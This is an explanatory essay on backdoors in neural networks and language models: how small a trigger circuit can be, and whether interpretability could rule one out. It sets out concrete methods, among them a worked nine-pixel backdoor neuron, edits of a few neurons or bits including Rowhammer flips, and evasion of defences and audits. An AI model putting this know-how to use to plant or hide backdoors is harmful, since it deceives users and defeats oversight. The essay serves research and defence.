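# How little network capacity a backdoor trigger needs

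## The argument that an explained network has no room for a backdoor

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a pattern of pixels, a word or a situation. On every other input the network works as its users expect, so they have no reason to suspect anything. Researchers have built backdoors into networks that handle images, sound and text, mostly to learn how an attacker might insert one and how a defender might detect it.

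Researchers have made working backdoors by changing a few neurons, a few weights or a single bit in a network. Others have shrunk trained networks so that they need less computing power, and have removed large parts with little harm. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, have become better at describing what individual parts do. Their progress suggests the argument that once every part of a network has an explanation, no part remains in which a backdoor could sit.

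### Networks, backdoors and triggers

A neural network is a long calculation. An image goes in as a list of pixel brightnesses, a text as lists of numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and a set of scores comes out, say one for each kind of road sign. The work in between falls to neurons, small units arranged in layers. A neuron takes in numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and passes on one number:

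output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here *f* is a simple fixed function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Large language models have billions of weights. Besides layers of neurons, they contain attention layers, which also have weights and carry information from one word to another.

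A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. It repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong the answers are and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. After training, the weights stay fixed. The network works, but nothing in the file of weights indicates what any of them is for.

Suppose a company obtains a network that classifies photographs of road signs. It performs well, but the people who trained it have made it answer "speed limit 80" whenever a small yellow square appears in one corner of the photograph, whatever the sign. The square is the trigger, and the forced answer is the backdoor behaviour. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) treats this design, a fixed patch over a fixed region of the image, as the standard construction. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding altered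 examples to the training data. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) distinguishes attacks that also falsify the labels of those examples from attacks that leave the labels correct, which are harder to detect.

Two percentages describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the backdoor behaviour. If the road-sign network classifies 980 of 1,000 unaltered photographs correctly, its clean accuracy is 98%. If it classifies 990 of 1,000 photographs of other signs as "speed limit 80" once the square is added, the attack success rate is 99%. Both figures are needed, because a broken network that labels everything "speed limit 80" has an attack success rate of 100%, and a network with no backdoor can have excellent clean accuracy. A working backdoor has a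 high attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy close to that of the same network without the backdoor.

### Why testing rarely finds a trigger

The usual test of a network measures its accuracy on clean inputs, and a competent attacker leaves that accuracy unchanged. To see the backdoor behaviour, a tester would have to present the trigger without knowing what it is. If the trigger is a patch of three by three pixels in a greyscale image with 256 levels of brightness, there are 256⁹ possible patches, about 4.7 × 10²¹, for each position in the image. A tester who tried a billion a second would need about 150,000 years to try them all at one position.

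That count exaggerates the difficulty somewhat. A trigger often still works when a few pixels are off, and defenders can start from an arbitrary patch and adjust it step by step towards whatever pushes the network's answers into one class. Neural Cleanse, a well-known defence, searches this way. But in the experiments of *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), neither Neural Cleanse nor any of four other defences neutralised the backdoors without making the model unusable. The search is harder still for language models, because nobody can list all the candidate triggers. A trigger may be a specific word, but *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) points out that it may equally be a style of writing or a sentence pattern, and the defender does not know its form in advance.

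Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for any algorithm, gives a more formal reason for pessimism. Many hard problems have solutions that are easy to check. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to verify, however long it took to fill in. A proposed trigger patch is harder to check, because one must confirm that the network assigns every possible image carrying the patch to the target class. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that deciding whether such a patch exists for a ReLU network is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which places it a level above NP, the class of problems with easily checked solutions. The result concerns the worst case and triggers that work on every image. Real attackers settle for triggers that work on most images, and real networks may be much easier to analyse than the ones in the proof.

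Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether an attacker could deliberately make a backdoor undetectable. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) sets out their definition, which compares two procedures. The first trains a network honestly, and the second produces a network together with a secret key that lets anyone who holds it change the network's answer by altering the input very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient computation can distinguish the networks produced by the two procedures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist for networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, assuming that a certain statistical problem is hard. This is a narrow class of networks, very different from modern language models.

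Both results apply even when the inspector has the complete weights, so being able to inspect a network rather than only test it does not by itself make a backdoor easy to detect. But the theorems don't rule out that a particular trained network has an orderly structure, that somebody could describe it, and that the description would be enough to determine whether a trigger exists.

### The hope of listing everything

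Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to produce such a description. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes it as a bottom-up study of features, neurons, layers and connections. It aims to find the precise computations that turn inputs into outputs, ideally in a form as explicit as pseudocode. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a car. A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out part of the computation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic programmes to open the black box and "understand all its pieces".

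In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an article in Anthropic's online Transformer Circuits Thread, Nelson Elhage and colleagues wrote that they would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, but that it was unclear how to show this. They thought the most promising route was to identify and list every feature in the model. A complete list would let researchers make claims about every feature, which would be a significant step towards saying that certain kinds of circuit do not exist.

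A model that represents the world will represent its unpleasant parts too, so they did not expect an auditor to search the list and find no feature for deception. The auditor would instead need a subtler claim, for instance that no feature connected with deception takes part in certain specified circuits. They also thought a full list might help with "unknown unknowns", because it would in a sense cover all of the network's behaviour, including behaviour nobody had thought to look for. A backdoor with an unknown trigger is a good example of such behaviour.

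Listing a network's features would take no extra work if every neuron stood for exactly one feature, because a list of the neurons would also be a list of the features. Elhage and colleagues suspected that real networks instead store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which they called superposition. They considered training networks without superposition, finding the overlapping features after training, and combining the two approaches. All three seemed possible for toy models but very difficult for large language models.

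In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) expressed the same hope in terms of worst-case behaviour. Machine learning normally measures how often a network is right on average over typical inputs. A claim such as "this model will never lie" covers every input, including strange ones that no test set contains. Olah suggested that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate over, and so a way to reason about all of a model's behaviour at once. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said the whole research direction had a significant chance of not working.

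A list is useful only if each entry makes sense on its own. A network's internal state is a long row of numbers, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the row. In a later Transformer Circuits Thread article, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues wrote that they saw no way to understand, search or enumerate such a space unless it splits into independent components that people can understand separately. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that an account of the mechanism can support statements about safety only if it holds for unusual inputs as well as usual ones. This matters for backdoors because an explanation that fits everyday inputs perfectly might not cover a photograph with a yellow square on it.

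### The argument in three premises

Applied to backdoors, the hope turns into an argument like this:

1. Researchers have given every component of the network a role in its ordinary behaviour.
2. A component with such a role has no room for another function.
3. A trigger circuit, meaning the components that detect the trigger and bring about the backdoor behaviour, needs components of its own, and more of them than the researchers could have overlooked.

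Therefore the network contains no trigger circuit.

This argument is a reconstruction, since no published work seems to assert all three premises, and Elhage and colleagues and Olah claim much less. Several texts come close to one part of it. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* sets certification as the final goal, meaning exhaustive claims about a model's behaviour on a precisely bounded set of inputs. Its examples include a proof that a circuit cannot bypass a guard layer unless a specific feature is active, which would rule out a whole class of behaviour by construction. But such a proof would not rely on how much of the network's capacity is in use.

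The idea that a network without spare capacity would be safe has a different source. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* describes attackers as exploiting over-parameterisation, a network's ability to learn more than its task requires. This does not show that attackers need spare capacity, so the idea does not follow from this alone.

Roger Grosse of Anthropic has come closest to using interpretability in this way. He sketched three safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting, and one of them rests on mechanistic interpretability. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL 4 safety case components* reports Grosse's statement that none of the sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage. The interpretability sketch relies on finding "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and monitoring whether they become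 active. If they activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find features that by design almost never activate in harmless use. Automatic methods for labelling a feature need examples of it activating. A component that served only a backdoor would also be hard to find, because it would not activate on any input the researchers had collected.

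The research groups best placed to defend the argument have also moved away from trying to explain networks fully. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of networks, but that its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work likely to help safety within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons were mostly practical, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour that had already occurred, and do not refute the older aim.

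### The best case for it

The argument is most convincing for very small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained one with six neurons to output the absolute values of three numbers. ReLU neurons can do this because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The trained network had a pair of neurons for each number, one active when it was positive and the other when it was negative, and it added their outputs together. Only 36 weights connect the neurons to the inputs and outputs, so a person can read them all. A little algebra then shows that the answer is right for every input, including untested ones. No neuron responds to a special combination of the three numbers, as a trigger would require.

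In this example, however, the formula determines the output for every input, so premises 2 and 3 are unnecessary and it doesn't matter whether the neurons had room for anything else. The argument from room matters for looser explanations, such as labels like "responds to cars". Such a label does not determine everything the neuron does, so someone who wants to exclude a backdoor must also claim that the labeled behavior leaves no room for more.

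The comparison with auditing a computer program is probably the main source of the argument's appeal. If a programmer hides a line in a login system that admits anyone who types a secret word, testers could try passwords for years without finding it, but an auditor who reads the program line by line will find it in an afternoon, because the line is there even if it never runs. Interpretability researchers have long used this comparison. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 article by Elhage and colleagues that likened their work to turning a program's machine code back into readable source code. Olah also compared studying circuits to studying a program's assembly instructions, which programmers seldom work with but can use to check any higher-level claim about the program.

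The comparison has limits, one of which is familiar to programmers. A compiler translates source code into the form a machine runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* describes how an attacker could alter a compiler to recognise the source code of a login system and insert a backdoor during translation. An auditor reading that source code would find nothing wrong. A researcher who explains a network works in the opposite direction, from the running version back to a readable one, but faces a similar problem, because the readable version may be clean while leaving out something in the weights.

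The other limit has no parallel in software. The secret line in the login system adds to the code, but a backdoored network usually has exactly as many neurons and weights as a clean one. Only their values differ, so an auditor usually can't find the backdoor by counting them.

Premise 1 looks much better supported than it did a few years ago. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls that a project he had started at OpenAI found in 2023 that about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. In *Neurons as an Interpretable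 Basis*, a companion study of a related model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave another AI model short written descriptions of neurons. It could then distinguish passages in which a neuron would fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things.

A role assigned to part of a network can fit the evidence and still be wrong. Olah describes an image network in which a simple statistical test detects "dog heads" one layer too early, because that layer already contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes that together predict a dog's head. Testingthewaters also objects that the Goodfire results depend on which texts the researchers examined, and would like to see the methods tried on gibberish, malicious prompts and the odd strings of characters that make some models behave erratically, which are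 the kinds of text that triggers tend to come from.

The case for premise 2 starts from the fact that a neuron passes on a single number, so the neurons that receive it cannot distinguish one cause of a high value from another. If a neuron that detects cars also responded to yellow squares, later steps would handle squares as if they were cars. This should either reduce accuracy or make the neuron's behaviour differ from its description. But there may be no damage to see on ordinary test data, because the neuron's second function never runs without the trigger.

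On premise 3, a trigger circuit does have to recognise the trigger and then override the answer the network would otherwise give. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* points out that a backdoor that switches off a language model's refusals must, whatever its trigger looks like, make the model bypass its safety mechanisms and produce the harmful text. But the network may already have some or all of the machinery for this. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* argues that every trained network contains internal directions that can serve as backdoors, because any network that tells classes apart must encode what separates them. On that view, an attacker only has to find a backdoor that already exists, and it is a mistake to look for "components of its own".

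### Which evidence bears on which premise

Audits of neurons and features test whether every component has a role, and how much the explanations leave out. Studies of superposition and direct measurements of what neurons contribute test whether a component with one role can take on another. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Pruning experiments, in which researchers remove weights, neurons or layers from a trained network, also test whether every component has a role, by measuring how much can be removed before there is a noticeable loss.

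The most direct tests of the claim that a trigger circuit is too big to overlook are experiments that create a backdoor by changing a handful of neurons, weights or bits. Backdoors acquired in training also test it, although the number of weights that changed can differ from the number that take part in the behaviour. One recent study bears on both this claim and the claim that an explained network has no room for a backdoor. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training on narrower data, in models that included some with planted backdoors. They report that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. A backdoor built from such functions might need few components of its own, and each reused component could already have an innocent and accurate description.

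## What the size of a backdoor means

The third premise is that a trigger circuit is too big for researchers to overlook. Testing this requires a measure of size, but researchers use several, and their values for the same change to a network can differ by a factor of a million or more. The change can also differ greatly in size from the part of the network that produces the backdoor behaviour.

### Counting what changed

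Edit size is the difference between a clean network and its backdoored version. The simplest measure is the number of weights whose values differ, counting the constants *b* as weights. Another is the number of bits that differ, since a computer stores each weight as a string of bits, often 32 of them. Flipping one bit can change a weight far more than flipping several. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while changing a weight from 0 to 1 flips seven bits.

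Counting neurons gives smaller figures than counting weights, because each neuron has many weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor made by editing seven neurons in an eight-billion-parameter language model. For each neuron, the researchers replaced three lists of weights, each as long as the list of numbers that the model passes from layer to layer. If that length is 4,096, which is common for models of this size, they replaced about 86,000 weights in total.

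Those 86,000 weights are about 0.001% of the model. Such percentages depend on what the researcher divides by. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) reports a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier that affects 30 parameters, or 0.069%. Thirty is 0.069% of about 43,500, roughly the number of weights in the network's last layer. The whole network has more than 14 million, so 30 parameters are under 0.0003% of it.

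The number of changed weights also depends on the number format. In one experiment by Warnecke and colleagues, a backdoor needed only three changed weights, but after conversion to the coarser numbers that specialised chips use, 43,739 weights differed from the clean version. The conversion divides the range between the smallest and largest weight into equal steps. With 8-bit numbers and weights between −1 and 1, each step is about 0.008 wide. A single new weight of 10 widens the steps to about 0.043, and almost every other weight then gets a different code. When they discouraged large individual changes, the backdoor needed 63 changed weights both before and after conversion.

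Rank measures how complex the pattern of a change is. The weights between two layers form a matrix, with a row for each receiving neuron and a column for each sending one. A change has rank one if it is the product of one column of numbers and one row, and rank *r* if producing it takes a sum of at least *r* such products. A rank-one change can alter all 16.8 million weights of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, although 8,192 numbers are enough to specify it. But a change to only ten weights has rank ten if no two are in the same row or column.

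Description length is the number of bits it takes to tell somebody who has the clean network how to produce the backdoored one. For *k* changed 32-bit weights out of *N*, a straightforward description takes

log₂ C(*N*, *k*) + 32*k* bits.

C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* weights out of *N*, so the first term covers which weights changed and the second covers their new values. Stating *k* itself takes a few more bits. The formula gives an upper limit, because a change that follows a pattern may have a much shorter description.

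An experiment unrelated to backdoors shows how far these measures can diverge. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) improved a language model's mathematics by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes). A fixed formula turns these numbers into changes to matrices throughout the model, which has 7.6 billion weights. Each change has a rank of at most two but can alter nearly every weight in its matrix. Accuracy on a set of school word problems rose from 76% to 91%. In a second set-up, the same model rose from 88.2% to 91.8%, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the test set-up.

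### A nine-pixel backdoor

A small network that classifies handwritten digits can illustrate the measures. Its input is an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network has one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and outputs ten scores, one for each digit. It has 784 × 256 + 256 weights and biases up to the hidden layer and 256 × 10 + 10 after it, for a total of 203,530 parameters.

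Let the trigger be a white patch of three by three pixels in one corner, and let the backdoor behaviour be the answer "0". One hidden neuron is enough. It has a weight of 1 for each of the nine corner pixels, a weight of 0 for the other 775, and a constant of −8.5:

*h* = ReLU(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₉ − 8.5)

The unit's outgoing weight is 40 to the score for "0" and zero to the other nine. When all nine pixels are white, *h* = 9 − 8.5 = 0.5, and the score for "0" rises by 40 × 0.5 = 20. The network then chooses "0" unless another digit was more than 20 points ahead. If the network converts its scores to probabilities with the usual softmax function, adding 20 points multiplies the odds in favour of "0" by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

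An ordinary digit sits in the middle of the image and leaves the corners black. The nine pixels then add up to 0, the sum inside the brackets is −8.5, and ReLU turns it into zero. The neuron adds 40 × 0 = 0 to the score, so all ten scores are the same as they would be without the neuron. Even eight white pixels out of nine give 8 − 8.5 = −0.5, which ReLU also turns into zero.

The rule has 11 non-zero weights: nine incoming, the constant and one outgoing. If the network had a blank neuron, with all its weights at zero, an attacker would need to change only these 11. Trained networks seldom have one, so the attacker would normally overwrite a neuron that already does something. That means changing 784 + 1 + 10 = 795 weights, because the other 784 must be set to zero to erase the neuron's old function. To avoid damage, the attacker would pick a dormant neuron, meaning one whose suppression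 barely changes the network's outputs on ordinary inputs.

| Measure | Blank neuron | Overwritten neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons changed | 1 | 1 |
| Weights changed | 11 | 795 |
| Share of all parameters | 0.005% | 0.39% |
| Bits flipped | 70 | around 13,500, depending on the old weights |
| Rank of the change | 1 in each of the two matrices | 1 in each of the two matrices |
| Description length by the formula | about 520 bits | about 32,900 bits |

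The last row exaggerates the difference. A shorter description would specify the neuron (8 bits), the nine pixels (68 bits), the target digit (4 bits) and the three values 1, −8.5 and 40 (96 bits), with the convention that the neuron's other weights become zero. This takes about 176 bits in both cases.

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, tested almost exactly this trigger on a real network. They gave five general-purpose language models the weights of a digit classifier with about 235,000 parameters and asked each to make a white three-by-three patch in the lower right corner produce the answer "0". All five edited networks had an attack success rate of 100%, and clean accuracy stayed at 94.99%. The smallest edit changed six weights. The other four changed between 913 and 8,475, and ordinary training on altered examples changed 214,748 for nearly the same result. The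 smallest possible edit may therefore be far smaller than a published count. Six changes can be enough here, fewer than the eleven above, because ordinary digits leave the whole corner black, so a detector can recognize the trigger without checking all nine pixels. Wang and colleagues caution that six changes may not suffice for other triggers or starting networks.

Whether such a neuron stays at zero depends as much on the images as on its weights. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) replaced their white square with a blue one for photographs of house numbers, because some of these photographs are already white in the lower right corner.

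### The edit and the mechanism

Mechanism size is how much of the network takes part in producing the backdoor behaviour, including parts that nobody changed. In the digit classifier with an overwritten neuron, the edit is larger than the mechanism. The edit changes 795 weights, but only 11 weights produce the behaviour. In a large trained network, the mechanism is often much larger than the edit, because the edit can use existing detectors.

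Zeng and colleagues confined their edits to the last layer of neurons in their language models. The trigger, an ordinary string of characters, could appear anywhere earlier in the text. The edited neurons receive only the list of numbers that reaches the last layer, so the earlier, unedited layers must have detected the string and passed that information forward. To check this, Zeng and colleagues fitted probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to the numbers entering the last layer. When the trigger appeared during a task, the probes could detect it in new tasks after training on few examples. When it was part of the user's request, the probes needed more examples and remained less accurate.

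The probes give weaker evidence than their accuracy suggests. One did better than chance even on texts cut off before the trigger appeared, so it must have relied partly on the kind of text in which that trigger tends to occur. But an edit can use such clues too, and the main conclusion still holds. The model recognises the trigger mostly with parts that the edit didn't change.

Hong and colleagues used a similar property of image networks. Some neurons respond to recognisable things such as wheels or faces, while others respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns and usually have little influence on the answer. The researchers looked for neurons that already responded somewhat differently when the trigger was present, then strengthened the path from those neurons to the target class.

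The experiment with 13 numbers is an extreme case. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little to store what a model needs to know about arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had this knowledge, so that training only had to change its style, for instance towards longer answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and training rewards correct answers. When they trained it to imitate written solutions instead, 13 numbers brought it only to 83%, and matching the performance of reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. The smallest edit that works therefore depends on how much of the desired behaviour the network can already produce.

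The distinction matters to an auditor because measuring edit size requires a clean copy to compare with the suspect network. Zeng and colleagues recommend that sites distributing models compare each one with the original it claims to derive from, because their kind of edit makes large changes to a few lists of weights. Without an original, the auditor can only study the mechanism, which may be large even when the edit is small. But a small edit counts against the third premise, which is about the components that a trigger circuit needs of its own.

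### Triggers fitted to the network

In the nine-pixel example, the attacker chose the trigger first and then changed the network to respond to it. An attacker can also choose a neuron first and then adjust the trigger's pixels until they excite it strongly. The trigger then holds much of the information that makes the backdoor work, so the weights need to hold less.

Warnecke and colleagues used fitted triggers and looked for the smallest number of weight changes that gave an attack success rate of 90%, because they wanted to hide the changes in a chip with little memory. With a trigger covering 1% of the image, their sparsest method needed 139 changes. It needed 13 at 2.25%, 3 at 4%, and 2 at 6.25%.

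The formula gives about 110 bits for two changed weights in a network of that size. The largest trigger has 50 × 50 pixels in three colours, so it can hold 60,000 bits at 8 bits per colour value. Most of those bits may be unnecessary, but the trigger has room for far more information than the edit contains. A larger patch also excites the chosen neuron more strongly because it covers more of the image, and Warnecke and colleagues do not separate this effect from that of the fitting.

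Hong and colleagues took the idea further, pointing out that an attacker has no reason to choose a patch before knowing which patches are convenient. In one version of their method, they adjusted the trigger so that neurons in a chosen layer responded to it very differently than to ordinary images, then edited only the layers after that one. They describe this as unifying backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors in a network whose weights nobody has tampered with.

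An adversarial example is the limiting case of a backdoor, in which no weights are edited and the trigger contains everything specific to the attack. The claim that two weights are enough is therefore much stronger for a trigger fixed in advance than for a fitted one. Wang and colleagues' six-weight result is of the stronger kind, because they specified the white patch before editing any weights.

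### What makes a trigger costly

A trigger circuit recognises the trigger with a threshold test and overrides the usual answer by shifting the output. In the nine-pixel neuron, the constant −8.5 sets the threshold and the outgoing weight of 40 shifts the output.

Hong and colleagues show how to build more complicated tests from single neurons. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ can be 0 or 1, then ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5) is positive only when both are 1, which makes the neuron an "and". Replacing −1.5 with −0.5 makes it an "or", and ReLU(1 − *x*) works as a "not". Any logical condition is a combination of these three, so some circuit of neurons can test any condition on black and white pixels. The network capacity a test uses depends on how many neurons its circuit needs.

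The number of pixels in a trigger poorly predicts how many neurons the backdoor needs. The neuron that detects the nine-pixel trigger computes an "and" of nine inputs, and an "and" of a hundred inputs would still take one neuron. If the backdoor instead had to respond whenever an odd number of the nine pixels were white, its output would have to rise and fall repeatedly as the number of white pixels grew. Each ReLU neuron can add only one bend to that curve, and the simplest construction takes nine neurons.

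A trigger that may appear anywhere takes a lot of capacity in the digit classifier too. A three-by-three patch fits into the image in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so a hidden layer of 256 neurons would be too small to give each position its own neuron. Many of those neurons would also respond to thick pen strokes. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, needs far less capacity for this trigger because it applies the same small set of weights at every position, so a single set of nine could detect the patch anywhere.

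Backdoors learned from altered examples often tolerate less variation in the trigger than an attacker would like. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) reports that a fixed three-by-three square of black and grey pixels worked less reliably when its position or appearance changed. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) examines triggers that vary in place and pattern, and reports that smaller ones were harder for a digit classifier to learn. Both results suggest that backdoors don't automatically tolerate variation in the trigger, but neither measures how many weights that tolerance needs.

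A backdoor can tolerate some changes to its trigger without extra weights. Replacing −8.5 with −6.5 in the nine-pixel neuron would allow two pixels to be missing, or all nine to be somewhat grey, but more images would set off the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls inputs on which a slightly altered trigger still works "robust inputs", and notes that more tolerance means more of them. A tester or an ordinary user is then more likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

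The network's spare capacity also matters. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) measures how far a classifier's parameters move, and whether its complexity grows, as it learns a backdoor. Classifiers with loose constraints on their flexibility could learn the backdoor without becoming more complex, while tightly constrained ones had to become more complex. This gives some support to the idea of spare capacity, but even the constrained classifiers could still increase their complexity.

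For language models, the theory is clearest on how the length of the output affects the size of a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues consider a backdoor that makes a model write a fixed text of *P* tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They prove that editing *P* neurons is enough if the model's internal states at the *P* positions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and the model can be made to choose each token. Their construction uses one neuron per token. For example, the third neuron becomes active only when the trigger is present and the model has already written the first two tokens. It then pushes the model towards the third.

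Zeng and colleagues also prove that fewer than *P* neurons cannot work, but only under the much stronger assumption that every successful edit needs *P* independent pushes to the model's internal state. Each edited neuron can push that state along just one fixed line, so *P* independent pushes require at least *P* neurons. In practice, some positions may be able to share a push, and others may need none, since a model that has started a familiar phrase may well finish it unaided. The researchers acknowledge that the length of the text does not determine the minimum.

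If the backdoor must write different texts in different situations, the same construction needs more neurons, one for every token in all the texts. Three texts of six, seven and nine tokens would need 22. Zeng and colleagues trained a single edit to express one command in 15 formats, since the programs that let a language model operate a computer expect commands in different forms. On new tasks, the edited model predicted the complete command in 75% of triggered cases for one format, 26% for another and 40% for a format absent from training. A similar edit to the same model with one fixed text had reached 83.7%. The drop fits the theory, but a shortage of data may also explain it, because the first two formats each had only 36 or 37 triggered training examples.

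A short output can still have large consequences. Zeng and colleagues point out that a brief command can download and run a program of any length. The number of edited neurons limits what the model writes, but the damage depends on what the model is permitted to do on the computer.

The capacity an abstract trigger needs depends mostly on what the network already represents. If a language model has an internal feature for a topic, a backdoor can use that feature to detect the topic in any wording, and may need little more capacity than one that responds to a single word. Zeng and colleagues tested only fixed strings. They mention that Grimes and colleagues (2025) had extended rank-one edits to triggers that are concepts, so an abstract trigger does not always require a complicated change. They also note that edits of this type lose exact control over the wording as the output gets longer.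 A digit classifier represents few concepts that a trigger could reuse. A trigger such as "written by a left-handed person" would need new detectors for the slant and shape of the strokes, and these could take up a noticeable part of the classifier's 256 neurons.

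## Backdoors made by changing a few neurons, weights or bits

Between 2018 and 2025, experiments reduced the smallest edit known to put a backdoor into a trained network from part of a layer to a single bit. These experiments test the third premise directly, because the researchers had both the clean and the backdoored network and could count the differences.

### The first edits

Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, attacked a face recognition system that admits people who show their face and state their name. Its 50-layer convolutional network, ResNet-50, turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers. If these are close enough to the average stored for the stated name, the system lets the person in. The attacker wants to be let in under somebody else's name, so the trigger is the attacker's own face, with nothing added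 to the photograph.

Dumford and Scheirer found their edits by trial and error. A program picked 1% of the weights in the network's first layer at random, added random amounts to them and tested the edited network on about 10,000 images. After several attempts, it kept the best version and moved on to another random 1%. The first layer of a standard ResNet-50 has 9,408 weights, so each attempt changed about 94, though the total could grow with each round.

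They tried 150 attacker-victim pairs, making 300 to 400 attempts for each. An edit counted as successful if the network accepted the attacker at least 40% of the time and its accuracy on all other inputs stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original 88.7%. Only 15% of the pairs produced such an edit, and the best few reached acceptance rates as high as 75%. But random search is a poor way to find a small edit, so the low success rate is weak evidence that good edits are rare.

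Hong and colleagues designed their changes instead of guessing, by strengthening neurons that already responded to the trigger. In the fully connected layers, where each neuron receives every output of the layer before, they used 3–10% of the neurons. In the first convolutional layer, they typically replaced one to three filters, which are small sets of weights that the layer applies at every position. They worked with handwritten digits, house numbers, faces and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Every backdoor they report had an attack success rate of at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points at most. These figures exclude combinations where the trigger did not suit the network, or where neither their method nor ordinary training on altered examples worked.

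With 50 images, Hong and colleagues' edits reached an attack success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10, whereas ordinary training needed at least 1,000 altered images to come close.

When the researchers interfered with the filters one at a time, the network lost less than five points of accuracy in about 90% of cases. They still avoided putting the backdoor in filters that were rarely active on clean images. When they then removed the least active filters until accuracy had dropped by five points, the attack succeeded at least 81% of the time. An auditor who inspected only the rarely active filters in these networks would probably have missed the backdoor.

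### From 84 bits to one

Other researchers have asked how few bits an attacker must flip in a network that is already running. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge. Repeatedly reading one row of the chip can make cells in neighbouring rows leak charge until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. A program could use it to alter the weights of a network on the same chip without permission to write to them. Only a few cells flip this way, so an attacker benefits from needing as few flips as possible.

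An early method is the Targeted Bit Trojan, or TBT ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). *TBT* (2019) reports that flipping 84 of the 88 million bits in a ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50, made the network classify 92% of triggered CIFAR-10 test images as the target class. In *ProFlip*, Chen et al. (2021) needed 12 flips in the same type of network for a success rate above 94%. They needed 15 for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

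Chen et al. say the best earlier method needed 28 to 34 times as many flips for the same success rate. Compared with 12 flips, that is at least 336, far more than the Targeted Bit Trojan's 84. If the Targeted Bit Trojan was the earlier method, the number of flips it needs either rises steeply between success rates of 92% and 94% or varies a lot between implementations.

Clean accuracy matters as much as the number of flips. In *Toward Realistic Backdoor Injection Attacks on DNNs using Rowhammer*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) reran the Targeted Bit Trojan on a ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 93.10%. With 95 bit flips, its attack success rate was 88.82%, but clean accuracy fell to 82.87%, a loss that ordinary testing would reveal. Their own method flipped 99 bits in the same network and reached an attack success rate of 95.26% while keeping clean accuracy at 92.95%.

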